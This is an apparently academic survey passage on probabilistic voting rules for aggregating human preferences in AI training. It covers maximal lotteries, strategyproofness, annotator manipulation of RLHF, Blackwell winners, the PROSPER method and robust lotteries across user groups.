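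Brandl and colleagues show that the same conclusion holds if composition-consistency, which some may find too demanding, is replaced by ordinary clone-proofness and a requirement that the rule accept a Condorcet winner whenever one exists. This version may be more persuasive because each of its three conditions is appealing in itself. They argue that, in practice, consistency prevents an organiser from gaining by dividing up the electorate or adding variants of an option.

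The original theorem describes an electorate by the fraction of voters who hold each ranking. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extend it to electorates with a finite number of voters. The rule must return at least one lottery, must accept any mixture of two lotteries that it accepts, and must meet four further conditions:

- Multiplying the whole electorate by any whole number does not change the result.
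- A single voter choosing between two options is not certain to get the worse one.
- If a small group joins any number of copies of an electorate and the result is always the same single lottery, the electorate alone also accepts that lottery.
- Whenever the rule returns several lotteries, some additional ballot would reduce them to one.

The theorem also assumes an unlimited supply of possible options, although each decision involves only finitely many. Brandl and Brandt show that if only five options could ever exist, another rule could satisfy both consistency properties and sometimes accept lotteries that are not von Neumann winners. For language models, an unlimited supply is a reasonable idealisation, since there is always another possible response.

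### Whether the lottery escapes Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can satisfy three conditions for every set of individual rankings. The group's ranking must be transitive, respect unanimous preferences, and satisfy independence, which Borda's rule violates when green affects the choice between red and blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe the maximal lottery as the only probabilistic voting system that "circumvents Arrow's impossibility theorem". Their claim relies on a theorem in Brandl and Brandt's *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), which changes Arrow's problem in several ways.

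In this version, people and groups compare lotteries as well as single options, and their preferences need not be transitive. Preferences must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a lottery does not reverse a strict preference, and convex, so that if two lotteries are both better than a third, any mixture of them is too. They must also satisfy a mild symmetry condition. Brandl and Brandt prove that only one rule treats all voters equally, respects unanimity and satisfies independence. This rule prefers lottery p to lottery q when the expected margin pᵀMq is positive, and its top-ranked lotteries are the von Neumann winners.

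Without the requirement of transitivity, which rules out cycles, simple majority rule on single options already treats voters equally, respects unanimity and satisfies independence. Its remaining problem is that a cycle leaves no winner. Allowing lotteries solves this, but the group still doesn't get the consistent ranking that Arrow asked for.

The independence condition applies to the group's preferences between lotteries, not to the probabilities in the winning lottery. In the running example, the six swaps that make A the Condorcet winner cut B's probability from 14 percent to zero, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The original lottery also gives C twice as much probability as B, even though 70 of the 100 annotators prefer B to C. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report that their game-theoretic method satisfied independence in the colour experiment, but blue was the Condorcet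 winner there with or without green. The lottery does meet a weaker condition, because it is still a von Neumann winner after an option with zero probability is removed.

The theorem also restricts people's attitudes to risk. When comparing two lotteries, each person must prefer the one that is more likely to give the outcome they like better in a single draw from each. Someone who ranks A > B > C must prefer a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C to getting B for certain, because they prefer A to B and A comes up twice as often as C. This holds even if A is only slightly better than B and C is a disaster. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments that support this model of choice, and they prove that it is the only one that works if people may rank the options in any order and a few other conditions hold.

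Standard expected-utility theory allows a person to turn down that gamble because C is so bad. If both individuals and the group must follow expected utility, Arrow's impossibility returns unless each person divides the options into only two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable, and is indifferent within each class. Brandl and Brandt show that in that case, with at least four options, approval voting is the only rule that treats voters equally and meets Arrow's other conditions. Approval voting picks the option that the most people find acceptable.

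## Whether voters can gain by misreporting or abstaining

A clone-proof rule stops an organiser from changing the result by adding variants of an option, but voters can also change it by reporting false preferences. In the running example, B wins under Borda's rule with 110 points to A's 105. If six of the 45 annotators who rank A > B > C report A > C > B instead, B falls to 104 points and A, their favourite, wins. Borda dismissed this objection by saying "My scheme is only intended for honest men", as Menton and Singh (2011) recount in *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions*.

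In about 105 CE, the Roman senate had to acquit, banish or execute a defendant. Pliny the Younger, who led the slightly larger group that favoured acquittal, proposed a single vote among the three outcomes instead of the usual separate votes on guilt and punishment. The senators who wanted execution feared an acquittal, so they voted for banishment.

### What Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved

A rule is strategyproof if no voter can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the other votes are. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a rule that picks one option without using chance can be strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, which always adopts the favourite of one fixed voter. This holds whenever voters may submit any ranking and at least three options can win. The problem doesn't arise with two options, because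 a vote can only help the option it names.

Allowing chance helps only a little. Gibbard proved in 1977 that random dictatorships are the only strategyproof lottery rules that never choose an option when there is another that every voter prefers. A random dictatorship picks a voter at random, not necessarily with equal chances, and chooses that voter's favourite, so it can miss a compromise that nearly everyone likes.

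Other strategyproof lotteries exist if unanimously inferior options may sometimes win. One draws two options at random and chooses whichever the majority prefers. A voter can influence only the contest between the two options drawn, so it is always best to answer honestly. Each option's probability of winning is proportional to its Copeland score. But a Condorcet winner wins only if it is drawn, which has a probability of 2/n with n options, or 20 percent with ten. According to *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024), no lottery that is strategyproof in Gibbard's sense can guarantee a Condorcet winner a higher probability than 2/n.

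### Two ways to compare lotteries

These results depend on when a voter counts as better off with one lottery than with another. Gibbard used stochastic dominance, which Brandl, Brandt and Stricker also used to define efficiency. Under this standard, one lottery is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every set of utilities that fits the voter's ranking. Someone who ranks A > B > C must prefer a coin flip between A and C to one between B and C. But stochastic dominance does not rank a coin flip between A and C against getting B for certain, because which is better depends on how much the voter likes B compared with A and C.

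Brandl and Brandt's version of Arrow's theorem requires an attitude to risk called pairwise comparison, under which a voter prefers the lottery more likely to give the better outcome. It can rank any two lotteries. For example, if a voter ranks B between A and C, a coin flip between A and C is exactly as good as B. A voter who prefers one lottery to another under stochastic dominance also prefers it under pairwise comparison.

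Under pairwise comparison, even one person's preferences over lotteries can be intransitive. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) gives the example of a voter who ranks A > B > C > D. This voter is indifferent between B and a coin flip between A and D. The voter is also indifferent between that coin flip and one between B and C, but prefers B to the second coin flip.

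### A lie that may or may not pay

Suppose Ana ranks A > B > C, Bob ranks B > C > A and Carla ranks C > A > B. Each majority in the cycle is 2 to 1, so the von Neumann winner gives each option a one-third chance. If Ana reports B > A > C instead, B beats both A and C by 2 to 1 and wins for certain. Like the senators who voted for banishment, Ana gives up her first choice to avoid her last.

Whether this benefits Ana depends on how much she values B. The table sets her utility at 1 for A and 0 for C.

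| Ana's utility for B | Expected utility if honest | Utility if Ana lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Stochastic dominance therefore cannot compare the two results. By pairwise comparison, Ana is indifferent whatever her utilities, because the honest lottery is as likely to give A, which she prefers to B, as C, which she likes less than B. Copeland's rule with random tie-breaking behaves the same way, because the honest votes give each option one win and the lie gives B two.

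This is a successful manipulation under Gibbard's definition because it helps Ana for some utilities. Brandt and Lederer study a weaker standard, under which a lie counts as manipulation only if it raises expected utility for all utilities that fit the voter's ranking.

### A lie that pays under all utilities

The von Neumann winner fails even the weaker standard. In the running example, it gives A 57 percent, B 14 percent and C 29 percent. Suppose the 15 annotators who rank C > B > A report C > A > B. A's win over B grows from 60–40 to 75–25, and the lottery becomes 40 percent A, 10 percent B and 50 percent C. C, their favourite, gains 21 points and A, their least favourite, loses 17, so they benefit under any utilities that fit their ranking. If only one of them misreports, C rises from 28.6 to 30.6 percent and A falls from 57.1 to 55.6 percent.

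The lie works because, in a cycle of three, each option's share is proportional to the margin of the contest between the other two. C's supporters can therefore help C by exaggerating A's win over B. They need to know which way the cycle runs, because if B beat A, the same lie would shrink B's margin and reduce C's share.

*On the Tradeoff between Economic Efficiency and Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Aziz, Brandt and Brill, 2013) gives an example with five voters in which one voter raises the probability of their top option from one third to three fifths by swapping the bottom two options on their ballot.

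### What no lottery can combine

For four or more options, Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong proved three theorems that largely rule out a lottery that avoids this problem while keeping the von Neumann winner's advantages. They judge both gains and efficiency by pairwise comparison.

- With four or more options and an odd number of voters, at least five, no rule that always picks a Condorcet winner is strategyproof.
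- With four or more options and at least three voters, but not four or six, no efficient rule that treats voters equally and options equally is strategyproof.
- With four or more options, no efficient rule that treats voters equally and options equally always makes a voter strictly better off by voting than by abstaining, except when abstaining already gives the voter the best possible result.

The first theorem holds for any even number of voters from ten up if the rule also gives the same result when every voter is copied the same number of times.

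Ana's example helps to explain the first theorem. Under any rule that always picks a Condorcet winner, Ana can make B win for certain, so the lottery from honest votes must give A at least as much probability as C, or she would gain by lying. Bob can make C win by reporting C > B > A, so B must get at least as much as A. Carla can make A win by reporting A > C > B, so C must get at least as much as B. Only equal probabilities meet all three conditions. With five voters and four options, similar reasoning shows that the rule must give a third each to A, B and C for one set of votes, and a third each to A, B and D for another. The two sets differ in a single ballot, and the voter who casts it prefers D to C and can lie to get D in place of C.

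The proof of the third theorem adds voters one at a time. It starts with ten voters, six of whom rank A first. B and C are interchangeable across the ten ballots. Efficiency and equal treatment require A to win with certainty. An eleventh voter, who ranks D > A > B > C, must gain by voting, so D must now get more probability than B and C together. Adding a twelfth voter, who ranks D > A > C > B, makes B, C and D interchangeable, so A must again win with certainty. The twelfth voter's ballot has removed D's chance of winning, and that voter would have done better by abstaining.

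With three options, each of the three conflicts can be avoided, though not necessarily by the same rule. In 1970, Richard Potthoff proposed a rule that picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives each option a one-third chance. When no contests tie, this rule is both efficient and strategyproof by pairwise comparison. Its drawback is that it ignores the size of the majorities. The von Neumann winner uses those margins, which is why voters can manipulate it even with three options.

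The von Neumann winner also fails Brandt and Lederer's weaker standard. They proved that with five or more options, no rule meets that standard if it depends only on the margins, treats options equally and never chooses a unanimously inferior option. They also found rules that come close, including one that picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise makes each option's probability proportional to a high power of its Copeland score. With that rule, no lie helps a voter under all utilities, and unanimously inferior options get very little probability.

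### How much protection the von Neumann winner gives

Meeting the weaker standard can do little to prevent misreporting in practice. Suppose there are five options. X is the Condorcet winner, beating Y and also beating Z1, Z2 and Z3 by one vote each. Y beats all three Z options, which form a cycle among themselves. A voter whose true ranking is Y > X > Z1 > Z2 > Z3 now moves X to the bottom of the ballot. X then loses to all three Z options, which leaves Y with three wins, each Z option with two, and X with one. Under Copeland's rule, Y wins for certain. If each option's probability of winning is instead proportional to the tenth power of its Copeland score, Y wins 95 percent of the time. Under this second rule, the lie does not violate the weaker standard, but only because a voter who strongly dislikes the Z options could care more about the small chance that one of them wins than about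 the improved chance of Y.

Under the von Neumann winner rule, if honest votes produce a Condorcet winner X, no single voter can gain by misreporting or abstaining, when gains are judged by pairwise comparison.

1. Options that the voter prefers to X still lose to X by at least one vote, because the voter already ranked them above X.
2. Options that the voter likes less than X can now beat X by at most one vote, because one ballot changes a margin by at most two.
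3. The new lottery must at least tie with X. It must therefore give at least as much probability to options that the voter likes less than X as to options that the voter prefers.

Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong report that in most cases where no option is even a weak Condorcet winner, some voter can manipulate the lottery if voters compare lotteries by pairwise comparison.

A more limited guarantee holds with or without a cycle. In a 2016 talk, Brandt described maximal lotteries as "very efficient, but only a little strategyproof". *On the tradeoff between efficiency and strategyproofness* (Aziz, Brandl and colleagues, 2018) shows that the lottery satisfies sure-thing strategyproofness if ties are settled by choosing a von Neumann winner with the largest possible support. This rules out lies that replace some options in the support with better ones without changing the probabilities of the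 others. For example, a voter who ranks A > B > C cannot turn a lottery of one third B and two thirds C into one of two thirds A and one third B. Nor can a voter replace a certain winner with a better one, or move all the probability to a separate set of options that are all better. Aziz, Brandt and Brill proved that groups of voters cannot do these things either. But the guarantee does not cover lies that only shift probability within the same support, such as the one that helps C in the running example.

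### Staying at home

The von Neumann winner does better on abstention. In *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015) proved that no voter can gain by abstaining, as judged by pairwise comparison. Let p be the winning lottery when everyone votes and q the winning lottery when a group abstains. Among all voters, p's expected margin over q is at least zero. Among the voters outside the group, it is at most zero, because q wins there. The group's own margin for p over q is the first margin minus the second, so it cannot be negative. A single voter is therefore never worse off for voting, and no group can abstain in a way that benefits all its members.

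Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more options, any rule that picks one option without using chance, and always chooses a Condorcet winner when one exists, sometimes gives a voter a reason to abstain. This is called the no-show paradox, and it affects both minimax and ranked pairs. Moulin's proof needed 25 voters. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) used a computer search to reduce the number to 12, the lowest possible.

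Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer also proved a converse. Suppose a rule always picks a Condorcet winner, gives the same result when the whole electorate is duplicated, and never lets a group gain in total by abstaining. Then it must always return a von Neumann winner. This supports choosing a von Neumann winner without relying on conditions about clones or merged electorates.

The guarantee does not extend to expected utility. Suppose two voters rank B > C > A and one ranks C > A > B, so B is the Condorcet winner. If two more voters join, both ranking A > B > C, they create a cycle, and the lottery becomes 60 percent A, 20 percent B and 20 percent C. By pairwise comparison the newcomers gain, because the lottery is more likely to pick A, which they prefer to B, than C, which they like less. But if their utilities are 1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C, their expected utility falls from 0.80 to 0.76.

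### How hard it is to find a successful lie

A voter who could gain by lying still has to work out which lie to tell. Under Copeland's rule, this is easy for one voter who knows all the other votes. The voter puts their chosen winner at the top of the ballot, then fills in the rest from the top down, each time adding an option that will not end up with more points than the chosen winner. If no remaining option qualifies, no ballot will work.

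Under Copeland's rule, finding a successful misreport is NP-hard for two voters acting together, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The proofs cover every value a tie could be worth except the usual half point, which was still an open case when Menton and Singh wrote their survey. Missing information also makes the task harder. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) considers a single voter who wants a ballot that will succeed however the unknown parts of the other rankings turn out. Under Copeland's rule, finding one is also intractable in the worst case, even if each of the other ballots leaves at most ten pairs of candidates undetermined.

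These results provide limited reassurance, because they concern the hardest cases with many options. With three options there are only six possible ballots, so a voter can check them all.

### Annotators who see only a few pairs

Annotators often answer questions about a few pairs instead of submitting a full ranking, but one false answer can still be enough to manipulate the result. Ana's false ranking differs from her true one only on A against B, and so does the lie that helps C in the running example.

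Suppose a separate group of 100 annotators votes on each pair in the running example. One annotator ranks A > C > B but, when asked to choose between B and C, answers B. This widens B's win over C from 70–30 to 71–29, which raises A's probability from 57.1 to 58.3 percent and lowers B's and C's. The annotator needs to know how the other contests stand to be confident that this will work, so a developer can reduce the risk by assigning pairs at random and keeping the running totals private.

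Limiting annotators to particular pairs can also make it harder for them to find a lie that helps them. *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation* (2009) considers voters whose votes carry different weights. With three options, a coalition can easily work out how to manipulate Copeland's rule if its members can change their whole rankings, but the problem is NP-hard if they can change only certain pairs.

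*Manipulative Elicitation* (2017) shows that an organiser can also sometimes make a chosen option win by asking voters about some pairs and not others. If the organiser must ask a minimum number of voters about each pair, finding such a selection becomes NP-complete, and therefore hard in the worst case, under a version of Copeland's rule for incomplete votes.

Standard RLHF can be manipulated by the same lies as Borda's rule, which it approximates. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that instead estimate each annotator's utilities and then combine them. It assumes that each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response. In one example, the first annotator values only accuracy, say, and the second only friendliness. Response X scores 0.5 on both, and response Y scores 0.75 on accuracy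 and 0 on friendliness. X has the higher total utility, 1 against 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike friendliness as much as they like accuracy, X's apparent total drops to 0.5 and Y wins. The first annotator's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a single lying annotator can make the trained policy almost arbitrarily bad under a recent method that maximises estimated average utility.

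With k annotators, a fully strategyproof method also cannot guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average utility. Suppose each of ten annotators has a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and another response is worth 0.99 to everybody. Random dictatorship always picks one of the favourites, so the average utility is 0.1 instead of 0.99.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates the weight that each annotator gives to each feature, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. A median is less sensitive to exaggeration than an average. If three annotators give friendliness weights of 0, 0.4 and 1, and the third claims a weight of 5, the average jumps from 0.47 to 1.8 but the median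 stays at 0.4. The guarantee of approximate strategyproofness requires that a policy can adjust each feature independently, which real text may not allow.

Under this method, the upper bound on what an annotator can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons they make, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The bound also depends on how well those comparisons cover what a policy might do. It is therefore weakest for an annotator who sees only a few pairs. Other researchers have proposed paying annotators so that honesty is profitable, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical.

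The median method aims at average utility, so its guarantee does not apply to training toward a von Neumann winner. In that training, the main protection against a lone liar is the number of other annotators. With 10,000 annotators in the same proportions as the running example, one false ranking would raise C's probability by about 0.02 percentage points. A coordinated group is a greater danger, because 15 percent of the annotators could raise C's probability from 29 to 50 percent.

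## When several criteria or groups must be satisfied: Blackwell winners and robust lotteries

A von Neumann winner wins at least half the time in one table of comparisons, but a developer may have several tables, such as separate ones for accuracy and clarity, or for English speakers and Spanish speakers. Averaging them produces a single table, but a lottery that does well on average can still do badly in one of the originals. Sometimes no lottery wins at least half the time in every table.

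### Why one lottery may not win on every criterion

Bhatia and colleagues prove this with the sharpest possible conflict between two options. Suppose A and B are driving styles, and everyone finds A more comfortable and B faster. A player picks A with probability p, and an opponent picks A with probability q. On comfort, the player wins by drawing A against B and ties when both draw the same style. The player's win rates are therefore:

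- on comfort: 1/2 + (p − q)/2
- on speed: 1/2 − (p − q)/2

The two always add up to 1, and the lower one is 1/2 − |p − q|/2. How high the player can keep it depends on who chooses first.

If the player commits first, the opponent picks the q farthest from p. When p is at least 1/2, the opponent always plays B, which leaves the player (1 − p)/2 on speed. When p is at most 1/2, the opponent always plays A, which leaves p/2 on comfort. The player's best choice is p = 1/2, which guarantees only 1/4.

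If the opponent commits first, the player can copy the opponent's lottery. Then p equals q, and the player wins half the time on both criteria. No reply wins more than half the time on both, because the two win rates add up to 1.

With one criterion, von Neumann's minimax theorem makes these two guarantees equal. Here they differ, at 1/4 and 1/2, because the opponent's two options are strong on different criteria. Against a coin flip, the opponent can win 75 percent of the time on comfort by playing A, or 75 percent of the time on speed by playing B. An opponent who commits to a mixture of A and B gets the average of the two results on each criterion, so the advantages cancel out.

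The equality holds again if the opponent chooses an option and a criterion together. Suppose the opponent chooses A and comfort half the time, and B and speed the other half. Every lottery then scores an average of p/4 + (1 − p)/4 = 1/4. A player who must commit first can therefore still find the best lottery with an ordinary linear program, with one inequality for each combination of option and criterion.

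No weighting of the criteria singles out the coin flip, even though it is the only lottery that guarantees 1/4 on both. If comfort has more than half the weight, A wins outright, and if it has less than half, B does. If the weights are equal, every lottery ties with every other.

### How the Blackwell winner is defined

In 1956, David Blackwell studied games with several payoffs. He replaced the single value of a game with a target set of all the payoff combinations a player would accept. Suppose this set is convex and, for every lottery the opponent might use, the player has a reply that reaches the set. Blackwell proved that the player can then bring the average payoffs as close to the set as desired over many rounds. In the driving example, copying the opponent's lottery is such a reply, so a player who keeps adjusting can approach a win rate of one half on both criteria.

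A developer who releases one policy cannot adjust it to each opponent, so Bhatia and colleagues adapted the idea to a single choice. Their definition has four parts.

1. The score vector of one lottery against another lists its win rate on each of the k criteria.
2. The target set S contains the acceptable score vectors. If a vector is acceptable, so is any vector that is at least as high on every criterion.
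3. A distance measures how far a score vector falls short of S. One common choice is the largest shortfall on any criterion.
4. The Blackwell winner is the lottery whose greatest distance from S, over all possible opponents, is smallest.

At least one Blackwell winner always exists, because this greatest distance changes continuously with the lottery's probabilities. If S is convex, the distance is a convex function of the probabilities, so standard optimisation methods can find the minimum. With one criterion and a target of one half, the minimum distance is zero, so the Blackwell and von Neumann winners coincide. Another special case uses a weighted average of the criteria, and S then contains every score vector whose average is at least one half.

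In the driving example, suppose the target is a minimum win rate, or floor, on each criterion. The lottery meets the comfort floor against every opponent only if p/2 is at least that floor, and the speed floor only if (1 − p)/2 is at least that floor. A lottery can meet both floors only if they add up to 50 percent or less.

| Comfort floor | Speed floor | Probability of A | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
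| 25% | 25% | 50% | None |
| 40% | 10% | 80% | None |
| 40% | 20% | 70% | 5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25 points |

Bhatia and colleagues also analyse the simplest method, which is to treat the estimated tables as if they were correct. When distance means the largest shortfall, the resulting lottery's largest shortfall exceeds the smallest possible one by at most twice the largest error in any table entry. With n options and k criteria, keeping this excess below ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to n²k/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, because there are about n²k/2 win rates to estimate and each takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. Five criteria therefore need about five times as many comparisons as one. For a target of at least one half on every criterion, they also prove that, with large enough samples, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant or logarithmic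 factor.

### A test with simulated driving

Bhatia and colleagues compared the two kinds of winner in a user study with five simulated driving policies. In the first phase, 50 people compared every pair of policies overall and on five criteria: which was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to collide. A careful policy beat each of the others overall, with 57 to 75 percent of the votes, so it was both the Condorcet winner and the von Neumann winner. It also won under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried.

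The researchers fixed two target sets before collecting data. The first gave each criterion its own floor, the highest being 40 percent for collision risk. The second put a floor of 25 percent on every criterion and also required the scores for aggressiveness and collision risk to total at least 90 percent. In the second phase, 41 people compared the two resulting Blackwell winners with the original policies. The last column of the table shows the result that averaging predicts, calculated from the first-phase votes on overall preference.

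| Target set | Blackwell winner | Preferred it to the careful policy | Predicted by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate floors | 30% careful, 31% opportunistic, 39% other policies | 29% | 40% |
| Combined requirement | 31% careful, 65% opportunistic, 4% other policies | 66% | 42% |

The opportunistic policy kept to the centre lane and moved ahead of other cars. On its own it lost to the careful policy by 61 to 39, yet 66 percent preferred a mixture that mostly used it. Bhatia and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0298, meaning that an evenly split population would produce a result at least this favourable about 3 percent of the time. But they tested two lotteries and needed only one to succeed. A simple correction for this doubles the figure to about 6 percent, so the evidence is weak by the usual standard.

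The study also did not test a lottery with one draw per ride, because the car redrew its policy every 18 time steps. A drive of 80 steps could contain five draws, so people were judging a blend of styles, which may explain why averaging predicted their votes so poorly.

This is also a problem for the theory, because Bhatia and colleagues assume averaging for each separate criterion, though not for overall preferences. On aggressiveness, averaging the first-phase votes predicts that 45 percent would favour the mostly opportunistic mixture over the careful policy, but 66 percent did. The study is evidence that a blended policy can be more popular than its parts, but it is weaker evidence that the Blackwell winner is the right way to find one.

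### Who chooses the target set

In the driving study, the researchers chose the target sets themselves. One choice produced a lottery that beat the careful policy and the other produced one that lost to it by 71 to 29, so the result depended heavily on how the sets were chosen. Bhatia and colleagues leave open whether the choice can be automated.

We can learn from data which targets are reachable, but choosing among them requires a value judgement. In the example with A and B, floors of 25 and 25 percent are reachable, and so are floors of 40 and 10, so we have to decide how much comfort to give up for speed. The choice of distance is also a value judgement, because measuring the largest shortfall treats missing a target by five points on collision risk as no worse than missing one by five points on quickness.

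Standard training also involves these judgements. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting one reward to conflicting opinions fixes the trade-offs between values but hides how. A target set at least makes those trade-offs explicit, so other people can dispute them.

The outcome also depends on which criteria are listed. When distance means the largest shortfall, even a trivial criterion can determine the outcome if it is the one on which the lottery falls furthest short. Listing a criterion twice changes nothing, whereas in an average it would double that criterion's weight.

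If the criteria stand for groups of people, the groups may try to influence the result. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes balancing several groups as partly a problem of mechanism design, the study of rules that work even when participants act strategically. Suppose one group favours A and another favours B, and each reports the strength of its preference on a scale from 0.5 (indifferent) to 1. If both honestly report 0.75, the lottery that does best for the worse-off group is a coin flip. If the group favouring A reports 1 instead, A's probability rises to two thirds.

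### A Blackwell winner for language models

Zhang and colleagues adapted the Blackwell winner to language models, using checklists in which each item is a criterion. They first set the same minimum win rate for every item. In that case, the Blackwell winner is the policy whose lowest win rate across all items and opponents is highest.

This definition is hard to use directly. A developer would have to train a second language model to find the strongest opponent each time the first model changed. Every policy might also score badly, even if some are clearly better than others, because the opponent can choose any responses and is judged on whichever item suits it best.

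Zhang and colleagues therefore move the KL penalty of RLHF from the model being trained to the opponent, which pays for departing from a fixed reference model. The value of a policy π on a prompt is

V(π) = min over w and π′ of [Σ wₖ Pₖ(π ≻ π′) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)],

where Pₖ(π ≻ π′) is the policy's win rate against the opponent π′ on item k, the weights wₖ add up to 1, and τ is the strength of the penalty. The policy with the highest average value over prompts is the Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner. If τ is very large, the opponent is simply the reference model. As τ approaches zero, the definition approaches the ordinary Blackwell winner, provided the reference model gives every response some probability.

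The training method, PROSPER, repeats four steps.

1. **Find the opponent with a formula.** For a given policy and item, the strongest opponent multiplies the reference model's probability of each response y by exp(−Pₖ(π ≻ y)/τ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the policy is a coin flip between A and B, the reference model gives them equal probability, and the item is comfort. The coin flip beats A 25 percent of the time and B 75 percent. With τ = 0.5 the opponent plays A 73 percent of the time, and with τ = 0.1 it plays A 99 percent of the time.
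2. **Find the worst item.** With the opponent given by a formula, the policy's value is a concave function of the weights. Such a function is lowest at a corner, where one item has all the weight. PROSPER therefore calculates the value for each item separately and takes the lowest, prompt by prompt.
3. **Rate the responses.** Each response gets a rating equal to its win rate against the opponent on the worst item. Responses from the reference model that the current policy struggles to beat count for more in this rating.
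4. **Update the model.** Ideally, every response's probability would be multiplied by exp(ηg), where g is its rating and η here is the step size, and then rescaled. There are too many possible responses to do this exactly, so PROSPER fits the model to the differences between pairs. If two responses have ratings of 0.7 and 0.4 and the step size is 1, the odds of the first against the second should rise by a factor of exp(0.3), or about 35 percent.

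No second model has to be trained to play the opponent. Methods for a single criterion often avoid this through self-play, in which a model competes with copies of itself. But the proofs that self-play works rely on the minimax theorem, so they do not carry over to several criteria.

Zhang and colleagues prove that after T rounds, at least one of the policies produced so far falls short of the best possible value by at most a constant times √(1/T) + √(Cε). Here ε is the error in fitting the pairs, and C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference model. The guarantee is therefore weak if the reference model almost never gives the best responses. It also doesn't identify which round produced the good policy.

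### What the language-model results show

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts from real conversations. A larger language model had written the checklists, and Qwen3-14B again compared the responses item by item. The baseline, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, scores each response separately on every item and combines the scores using weights from a language model.

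The table gives results on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat, and AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. The controlled scores adjust for judges' tendency to favour a certain style or longer answers. The two simplified versions of PROSPER each remove one part of the method.

| Model | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
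| Before training | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.32 |
| Checklist baseline | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.24 |
| PROSPER with one verdict on the whole checklist | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.21 |
| PROSPER with the reference model as opponent | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.64 |
| Full PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.61 |

The full method scored highest on three of the four measures. On Arena-Hard it gained 6.8 points over the original model, but only 1.9 with style control, so much of the improvement may be stylistic. The evidence for separating the criteria is mixed. Separating them added 5 points on Arena-Hard compared with a single verdict, but nothing meaningful on AlpacaEval, where the single-verdict version was slightly ahead after adjusting for length. With a 3-billion-parameter model the difference was much larger, at 20.94 to 7.4 on the length-controlled score.

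The comparison with the checklist baseline depends on which version is used. Zhang and colleagues trained their own so that both methods would share the same optimiser. The version released by the baseline's developers scored 28.08 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, well above the 17.24 in the table but still below PROSPER. With PROSPER, the average over five tests of knowledge, reasoning and exact instruction following fell slightly, from 72.55 to 71.70.

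Language models wrote the checklists and judged the responses in both training and the benchmarks. The benchmark judge, GPT-5 mini, was not used as the judge in training, so the gains don't come only from exploiting one judge's quirks. But different judges can share a bias, such as favoring long answers. Zhang and colleagues also used Arena-Hard to choose how many response pairs to keep for training, so the scores on that test are less independent. They list only one random seed.

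These results support PROSPER as a way to satisfy language-model judges, but they are much weaker evidence about how well it would serve people whose interests conflict. One good answer can often satisfy every item on a checklist, whereas no driving style in the earlier example was both the most comfortable and the fastest. The method also holds every item to the same minimum, so a minor item can direct the training on a prompt if the model does worst on it.

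### When the mix of groups is uncertain

The same problem arises when the tables represent groups of people. A developer who pools the votes must decide how much each group counts, and the von Neumann winner can depend on this decision. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer Model 1 to the other two, and Model 2 to Model 3. Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle, with Model 1 beating Model 2, Model 2 beating Model 3 and Model 3 beating Model 1. Every majority is 80 to 20.

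If English speakers make up 51 percent of the population, Model 1 is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. If they make up 49 percent, the pooled majorities form a cycle, and the three-option formula gives Models 1 and 3 about 49.5 percent each and Model 2 about 1 percent. Keeping Model 1 would be only slightly worse, as with the earlier jumps near a tie, because moving a share δ of the population from one group to another changes a lottery's win rate against any option by at most δ.

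The more serious problem is that when Model 1 wins for certain, Spanish speakers as a group prefer Model 3 to it by 80 to 20. A robust lottery guards against this by maximising the lowest win rate over a range of possible population mixes. If any mix is possible, the worst case is always a population made up of one group.

| Lottery over Models 1, 2 and 3 | Lowest win rate, English speakers | Lowest win rate, Spanish speakers |
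|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 50% | 20% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 30% | 50% |
| 67%, 33%, 0% | 40% | 40% |

The last row is the robust lottery. It gives a third of the probability to Model 2, even though both groups prefer Model 1 to Model 2, because Model 2 beats Model 3 among Spanish speakers. This makes the lottery worse for English speakers than choosing Model 1 every time.

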